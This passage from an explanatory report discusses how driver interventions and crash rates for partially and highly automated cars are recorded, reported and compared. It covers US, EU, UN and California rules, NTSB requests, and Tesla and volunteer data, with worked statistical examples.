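The comparison therefore needs moments from ordinary driving, chosen at random from all the time the automation was on. In an invented example, the driver had not used a pedal for over a minute before 30 of 50 crashes and before 80 of 200 comparison moments.

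rate ratio = (long gaps ÷ short gaps in crashes) ÷ (long gaps ÷ short gaps in comparison moments)

This gives (30 ÷ 20) ÷ (80 ÷ 120) = 2.25, so crashes were 2.25 times as frequent per hour when the gap was over a minute. The 95 percent interval is about 1.2 to 4.2. This ratio can't be calculated from the 50 crashes alone.

The comparison moments should come from the same car models, software versions and driving modes, and from similar roads, traffic and times of day. Otherwise, differences in these conditions will partly account for the result. For example, drivers leave the pedals alone for longest on quiet highways, where there may be few hazards but the speed is high. Using earlier driving by the same person also removes lasting differences between cautious and careless drivers, but not temporary ones, such as alcohol on the night of the crash.

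A driver who brakes hard just before impact resets the time since the last pedal use to zero, so a very late response looks like a recent interaction. It is better to measure this time at the moment the hazard first became visible and to compare it with moments that had a similar view of the road. In the San Antonio crash, the hazard became visible about 12 seconds before impact, 7 seconds before the in-vehicle records began.

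Short records make the comparison almost useless for pedals. If drivers in hands-free mode press a pedal at random, once every two minutes on average, the time since last pedal use will be above 5 seconds for 96 percent of ordinary driving. Most crash records would therefore show "at least 5 seconds" even if the time since last pedal use had no effect on risk. A 20-second record would help only a little, because the time since last pedal use would still be above 20 seconds for 85 percent of ordinary driving.

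### What recorders must store

In the United States, the federal regulation Part 563 specifies what an event data recorder must store if a car has one. In December 2024, NHTSA extended the required recording period before a crash from 5 to 20 seconds and raised the sampling rate from 2 to 10 readings a second. A 20-second record would have covered the San Antonio driver's pedal use from before the Honda came into view, but the rule would not have required the record to show whether BlueCruise was on.

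Carmakers petitioned against the timetable. In May 2026, NHTSA's final rule *Event Data Recorders* (2026) delayed the longer recordings, which will now be phased in over four years from September 2028. For several more years, then, new cars may still be sold with recorders that keep only 5 seconds.

European rules require more. According to the NTSB, the European Union has required recorders in new passenger car models since July 2022 and in all new passenger cars since July 2024. It says the recorders must store the state of all safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before the event that triggers the recording. The rules do not name partial automation, but a record that includes adaptive cruise control and automatic steering shows whether both were on at the same time.

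UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, requires a log of timestamped events instead of a continuous recording of the last few seconds. The log includes each time the system switches on or off, the driver overrides it, or it issues a takeover request. Such a log takes up little memory and can go back months. China's mandatory standard GB 44497, which took effect in 2026, also requires data recording for automated driving at Level 3 and above. Neither rule applies to Level 2 systems such as BlueCruise.

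An event log would solve much of the problem with lower bounds. If a car stored only the time of the latest brake press, accelerator press, steering input and button press, investigators could calculate exactly how long before the crash each one happened, however long that was. They would still need a high-frequency recording of the last seconds before the crash to see how hard the driver braked or steered.

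### What the NTSB asked for

In 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand a crash with automation. The data was to include the "frequency and duration of control actions". An investigator could use this to calculate an intervention rate and the time since the last interaction. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to apply that definition to new cars, and to make manufacturers report crashes and the miles driven with the automation on.

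Neither agency introduced such a recording requirement. NHTSA had planned to consider adding data on partial automation to Part 563 but dropped the plan in 2025. In its 2026 report, the NTSB closed the old requests, judging the response to them unacceptable, and replaced them with its more specific list of system states, alerts and faults.

This list is easier to turn into a regulation, and the data on it would have settled basic questions in San Antonio, such as whether the automation was on and which alerts the driver received. But it no longer includes the frequency and duration of control actions. Part 563 already requires pedal data, which provides some of this information, but only for the last few seconds. The list also omits the miles driven with the automation on, so even full compliance would not provide the data on ordinary driving needed for a comparison.

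In letters dated April 14, 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford to reply within 90 days, by July 13. It is unclear whether NHTSA has replied. The rule it published in May changed the timetable for longer recordings but did not add the Level 2 data that the NTSB had requested.

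## Reporting interventions to regulators and the public

California has the longest-running public record of interventions. From 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated vehicles to report their disengagements every year. The DMV ended these reports in April 2026 and now collects other data. Neither the old rules nor the new ones cover Level 2 cars, so public data on those cars comes mainly from federal crash reports, manufacturers and volunteers.

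### What California counted

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the automation because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For a car with no driver, switching off counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it. Switching off to leave the highway or end a shift did not count, and neither did an override that left the automation on.

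This legal count can be far smaller than the count engineers use. Waymo's cars had more than 27,000 disengagements in the 6.1 million miles around Phoenix that Schwall and colleagues studied, or at least one every 226 miles or so. In California in 2025, Waymo reported one every 19,234 miles. Much of the difference probably comes from the narrower legal definition, though the software, year and cities also differ.

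Companies had to report the cause of each disengagement, who or what started it, and the type of road. According to Automotive Fleet, Google's first report listed 272 disengagements in which the software detected a failure and 69 in which the test driver took over for safety. Companies also had to report each vehicle's monthly mileage, but not its mileage on each type of road. Readers could therefore count the disengagements on freeways and on city streets, but could not calculate the rate per mile for either.

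The reports came from companies with a permit to test, with or without a driver on board. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), they left out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and all systems below Level 3. They also left out commercial service under a deployment permit. This last omission is large, because Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

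Koopman objects that excluding Level 2 gives companies a reason to choose that label. The new regulations keep the exclusion but let the DMV decide for itself whether a vehicle belongs at Level 3 or above, using evidence such as demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage.

### The last published year

The last reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, when companies drove over 9 million test miles. The total the year before was 4,498,066, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Most of the increase came from testing without a driver, which rose from 552,895 miles to 4.192 million.

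Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives miles and disengagements for three companies. The intervals below come from applying the exact Poisson method to those counts.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 (39,000–99,000) |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 (17,000–22,000) |
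| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 (570–735) |

The three companies' miles add up to 4.7 million, which is close to the 9 million minus the driverless miles. The table therefore probably covers only testing with a driver on board.

Nuro's cars averaged 646 miles between disengagements. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, concluded that the cars could not go 700 miles without human intervention. But if disengagements occurred at random at that rate, about a third of all 700-mile stretches would have none.

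The group also pointed out that Nuro had averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement a year earlier. A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the totals do not show whether the software got worse, the routes got harder or the company started reporting more events.

### Why the companies are not comparable

The DMV warns that it did not design the reports to compare companies. The Robot Report gives two reasons: companies report their own figures, and the figures don't show what kind of driving the cars did.

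Route choice can greatly change a company's reported miles per disengagement. Suppose the same software averages one reportable disengagement every 500 miles in the city and every 5,000 miles on the highway. A company that drives 80 percent of its test miles in the city would average about 610 miles per disengagement, and one that drives 20 percent there would average about 1,800.

Companies also have to judge when safety "required" a takeover. If a test driver brakes for a cyclist, one company may report the event because the driver thought braking was necessary. Another may leave it out because a simulation showed no collision without the braking. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) criticized the inconsistency in what different teams report.

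Reported figures also depend on the instructions given to test drivers. Suppose two companies use identical software, and each company's cars encounter 100 ambulances, ten of which the software would mishandle. The first company tells its drivers to take over whenever they see an ambulance. They take over 100 times, and the company may report none of these takeovers because they were routine. The second company's drivers wait to see what the car does, and the company reports ten takeovers. The second company learned more about its software despite its worse figure, but it also took more risk on public roads.

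A single company's figures over several years avoid some of these problems. Google's first report gives about 1,240 miles per disengagement. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reported about 5,600 for 2017 and 11,000 for 2018. By 2025 the figure had risen fifteenfold from the first report, which is hard to explain without better software. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, because the early miles were mostly in the suburbs around Mountain View and the company could change its routes, its instructions and its interpretation of the rule.

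### The case for keeping the reports

In 2018, Automotive Testing Technology International quoted Consumer Watchdog's argument that crash and disengagement reports show the public the state of the technology. The group wanted the reports to continue once the cars went into service. A California bill, AB 3061, would have required this from July 2025, but the DMV confirmed in February 2026 that deployed cars were still exempt.

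The argument has some merit, because the reports included a plain-language description of each disengagement. A crude figure can also lead people to ask useful questions. Without the reports, few people outside Nuro would have known that its disengagement rate had tripled.

The California DMV argues in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reports did not provide meaningful safety insights and that the new reports will reflect actual failures rather than cautious driving. Commenters who wanted the change had also complained about the work of reporting routine disengagements.

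The text of the old rule required companies to report only failures and takeovers that safety required, although the DMV describes it as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. The better argument against the old reports is that nobody outside a company could check how it had applied the rule.

### What companies report now

The new regulations took effect on April 28, 2026. According to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), most of the new reporting started 120 days later, on August 26, with the first quarterly reports due by September 30. The reporting duties depend on the permit.

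| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miles in autonomous mode | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Takeovers after system failures | Monthly | No | Quarterly, at Level 3 |
| Immobilized vehicles | No | Monthly | Quarterly, at Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | No |

The last disengagement reports cover the period through November 2025, so takeovers from December 2025 until August 26, 2026 will apparently not appear in either series.

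California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the final regulations, defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the automation from reliably doing its part of the driving, and the definition includes degraded performance. A company must report the time, place and cause each time a test driver takes over in response to such a failure. This applies even if a simulation predicts that nothing would have happened without the takeover, so companies can't use such predictions to reduce the number they report.

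Hard braking must meet three conditions:

- The car loses at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph).
- It brakes at more than 5 m/s², roughly half of what emergency braking on dry asphalt can achieve, for at least 0.5 seconds.
- The road has a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

Braking at 5 m/s² for half a second reduces speed by only 2.5 m/s, so a car braking at that minimum rate must do so for about 0.6 seconds to meet the first condition. Companies must also report what object the automation identified as the reason for braking, its distance and the closing speed. Readers can calculate the time to collision from the distance and closing speed.

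The braking data include only braking by the automation. If a test driver brakes hard because the automation did not, the data omit the event, however close the car came to a collision.

### Which events the new rules catch and miss

The examples below are invented. All but the last two involve a prototype with a test driver on board.

| Event | Old reports | New reports |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails and the driver takes over | Yes | Yes, as a system failure |
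| The software misjudges a cyclist, with no malfunction, and the driver brakes | Yes, if safety required it | Unclear |
| The driver takes over early as a precaution | Only if the company thought safety required it | No |
| The automation brakes hard for a shadow on a 45 mph road, and the driver does nothing | No | Yes, as hard braking |
| It does the same on a 25 mph street | No | No |
| A driverless test car stops in a traffic lane and a truck tows it away | Yes, if safety required switching it off | Yes, as an immobilization |
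| A driverless taxi in commercial service does the same | No | Yes, as an immobilization |

The misjudged cyclist is the most important case because the software has made a dangerous decision even though nothing in the car has broken, and finding such decisions is a main purpose of road testing. A company could reasonably argue that software working as designed has not malfunctioned. The causes it must choose from include the actions of other road users and the weather, which suggests a broader reading, but the definition still requires a malfunction. Companies that read it narrowly will report fewer interventions even if their cars have not improved, so the old and new figures should not be combined into one trend.

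The 35 mph condition excludes most city driving. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), pointed out in comments on a draft that almost no street in the city has a limit that high, although most of California's automated driving had taken place there. The final rule kept the condition. SFMTA also warned that hard braking can be a sign of excellent driving or of driving that was already too risky. A count of braking events doesn't show which, so the details of each event matter more than the total.

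An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in an "active travel lane" and cannot continue, so someone must retrieve it or drive it. SFMTA objected that companies could decide for themselves which lanes are active. It also feared that they would not count a car that waits half an hour for remote help and then drives on.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. According to the California State Assembly, the cars eventually completed their trips. Many of these stops might not count under the new definition, although they blocked traffic.

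The new reports improve on the old ones by covering cars in commercial service and by appearing monthly or quarterly. But they still give only statewide miles. SFMTA had asked for miles by county and large city, which are needed to compare rates in San Francisco with those on suburban roads.

Since July 1, 2026, police have also been able to report an automated car that breaks a traffic law by issuing a notice to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. These notices could bring to light cases where a car runs a stop sign and its test driver doesn't intervene, but only if an officer sees it happen.

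### Federal crash reports for Level 2

For Level 2 cars, the main public data in the United States come from reports required by NHTSA's Standing General Order, which dates from 2021 and was last amended in June 2025. Manufacturers must report certain crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. These include crashes that kill someone, send someone to the hospital or set off an airbag. The order does not require manufacturers to report interventions or the miles driven with the system on.

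The 30-second window keeps a crash in the data if the system switched itself off, or the driver took over, just before impact, but it also includes crashes that may have had nothing to do with the automation. At 60 mph, a car travels half a mile in 30 seconds. If drivers switch the system off every ten miles, the window can add as much as half a mile of manual driving for every ten automated miles. A report under the order therefore shows only that the system had recently been on and doesn't establish that it caused the crash.

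Through December 2025, Tesla had filed about 85 percent of the Level 2 incident reports. This share does not measure relative risk, because the data collected under the order do not include how far each company's cars drove. In an invented example, one company reports 85 crashes in 1,700 million miles and another reports 15 in 150 million. The first has filed 85 percent of the reports, but its rate is 0.05 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.1 for the second.

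Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they hear about. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data will file more reports than one whose cars do not. The Fords that the NTSB examined do not transmit even airbag deployments. If the second company in the example had learned of only half its crashes, its true crash rate would be four times that of the first.

Tesla doesn't learn of every crash. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in 2024, it noted that Tesla's data came mostly from crashes that had set off an airbag or a similar restraint, and that airbags deploy in only about 18 percent of crashes reported to police. The federal data are useful for finding individual crashes to investigate but cannot be used to rank manufacturers.

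California now requires its permit holders to send the DMV the same crash reports that they file under NHTSA's federal order, and to keep doing so even if NHTSA withdraws the order. The requirement does not cover Level 2 cars, which need no permit.

### Monitoring under UN Regulation 171

Countries that apply UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) require manufacturers to monitor how Level 2 systems perform after sale, which the regulation covers in a separate chapter. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary of a proposal for the regulation, manufacturers must report safety-critical occurrences to the authorities that approve the cars and send them periodic reports containing specified data.

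In principle, this is better than the American order, because regular reports can describe ordinary driving as well as crashes. But the reports go to the approval authorities, so they do not give the public a figure to check. The requirements are still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* lists a July 2025 proposal from Germany and the United Kingdom to amend the performance reporting, and a German paper on monitoring from that September.

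### Figures for Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. The best-known figures for it are crash rates from Tesla and disengagement rates from volunteers.

In November 2025, Tesla reported about 5 million miles between major collisions in North America with the system on, compared with about 700,000 miles for the average US driver. A collision was "major" if it set off an airbag or another restraint that works only once. Tesla counted a collision as happening with the system on if the system had been on at any time in the five seconds before impact.

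Tesla's five-second window is much shorter than NHTSA's. If a driver takes control ten seconds before a crash, the federal data count it as a Level 2 crash, but Tesla's data count it as a manual-driving crash. A five-second window includes crashes that follow a last-moment takeover, but misses those where the system creates a dangerous situation and switches off a little earlier. Publishing the crash rate for several windows would show how much the choice of window affects it.

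Tesla has data from a very large number of miles driven in its customers' cars, so chance is a minor problem. The main weakness is the comparison with the average US driver, who has an older car, often without automatic emergency braking, and drives on every kind of road in all weather. Tesla's customers choose when to switch the system on, and may drive themselves when conditions are bad. A fairer comparison would use the same models, driven manually on similar roads in similar conditions.

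Even a fair comparison would measure the driver and the software together. If drivers prevented 99 of every 100 major collisions that the software would otherwise have caused, the software alone would have one every 50,000 miles instead of every 5 million. Tesla's figure doesn't include a count of interventions, so readers can't tell from it how much of the safety comes from the driver.

Some Tesla owners try to fill this gap by voluntarily logging their drives and disengagements on the FSD Community Tracker, an independent website. The site calculates the miles per "critical" disengagement, meaning one for a safety problem such as a likely accident or a missed red light. In 2025 its figures ranged from hundreds to thousands of miles, depending on the software version. These figures are compatible with Tesla's 5 million miles, because most critical disengagements would not have ended in a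 crash that set off an airbag.

Each owner decides what is critical, without the independent review that researchers use for such labels. The owners also choose to take part, so, like the volunteers in ADAS-TO, they may not be typical drivers.

Owners' choices about which drives to log can change the result even more. Suppose owners make 1,000 drives of 20 miles each, and 20 of the drives have one critical disengagement each. The true rate is one per 1,000 miles. If the owners log all 20 of those drives but only half of the uneventful ones, the site will show one per 510 miles. If they log every uneventful drive but only half of those with a critical disengagement, it will show one per 1,980 miles. Logging every drive automatically would remove this error, but people would still disagree about which disengagements are critical.

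A new version also starts with very few miles, so its early figures tend to fluctuate, and a striking one may disappear within weeks.

### What a published rate must state

A reader can judge an intervention or crash rate only if whoever publishes it states the following:

- What counts as an event, including whether overrides, planned maneuvers and takeovers started by the system count.
- Who decided which events were relevant to safety, by what rule, and whether anyone independent checked.
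- The automation level, the car models and the software versions.
- The number of events and the miles or hours with the automation on, not just the ratio between them.
- For crashes, how long before impact the automation could have been off and still count.
- The dates, places, types of road, traffic and weather.
- How many drivers took part, how they were chosen and what instructions they had.
- Which drives or events are missing, and how the publisher would have learned of them.
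- An uncertainty interval that allows for clusters of events from the same driver or place.
- For any comparison, the same details about the other group.
- What evidence there is that drivers noticed the hazards, since a low count may mean that they did not.

Anyone who reports the time since the last driver interaction also needs to list the actions that reset the clock, explain how responses to alerts are treated, and state whether the figure is an average interval, an average elapsed time or a percentile.
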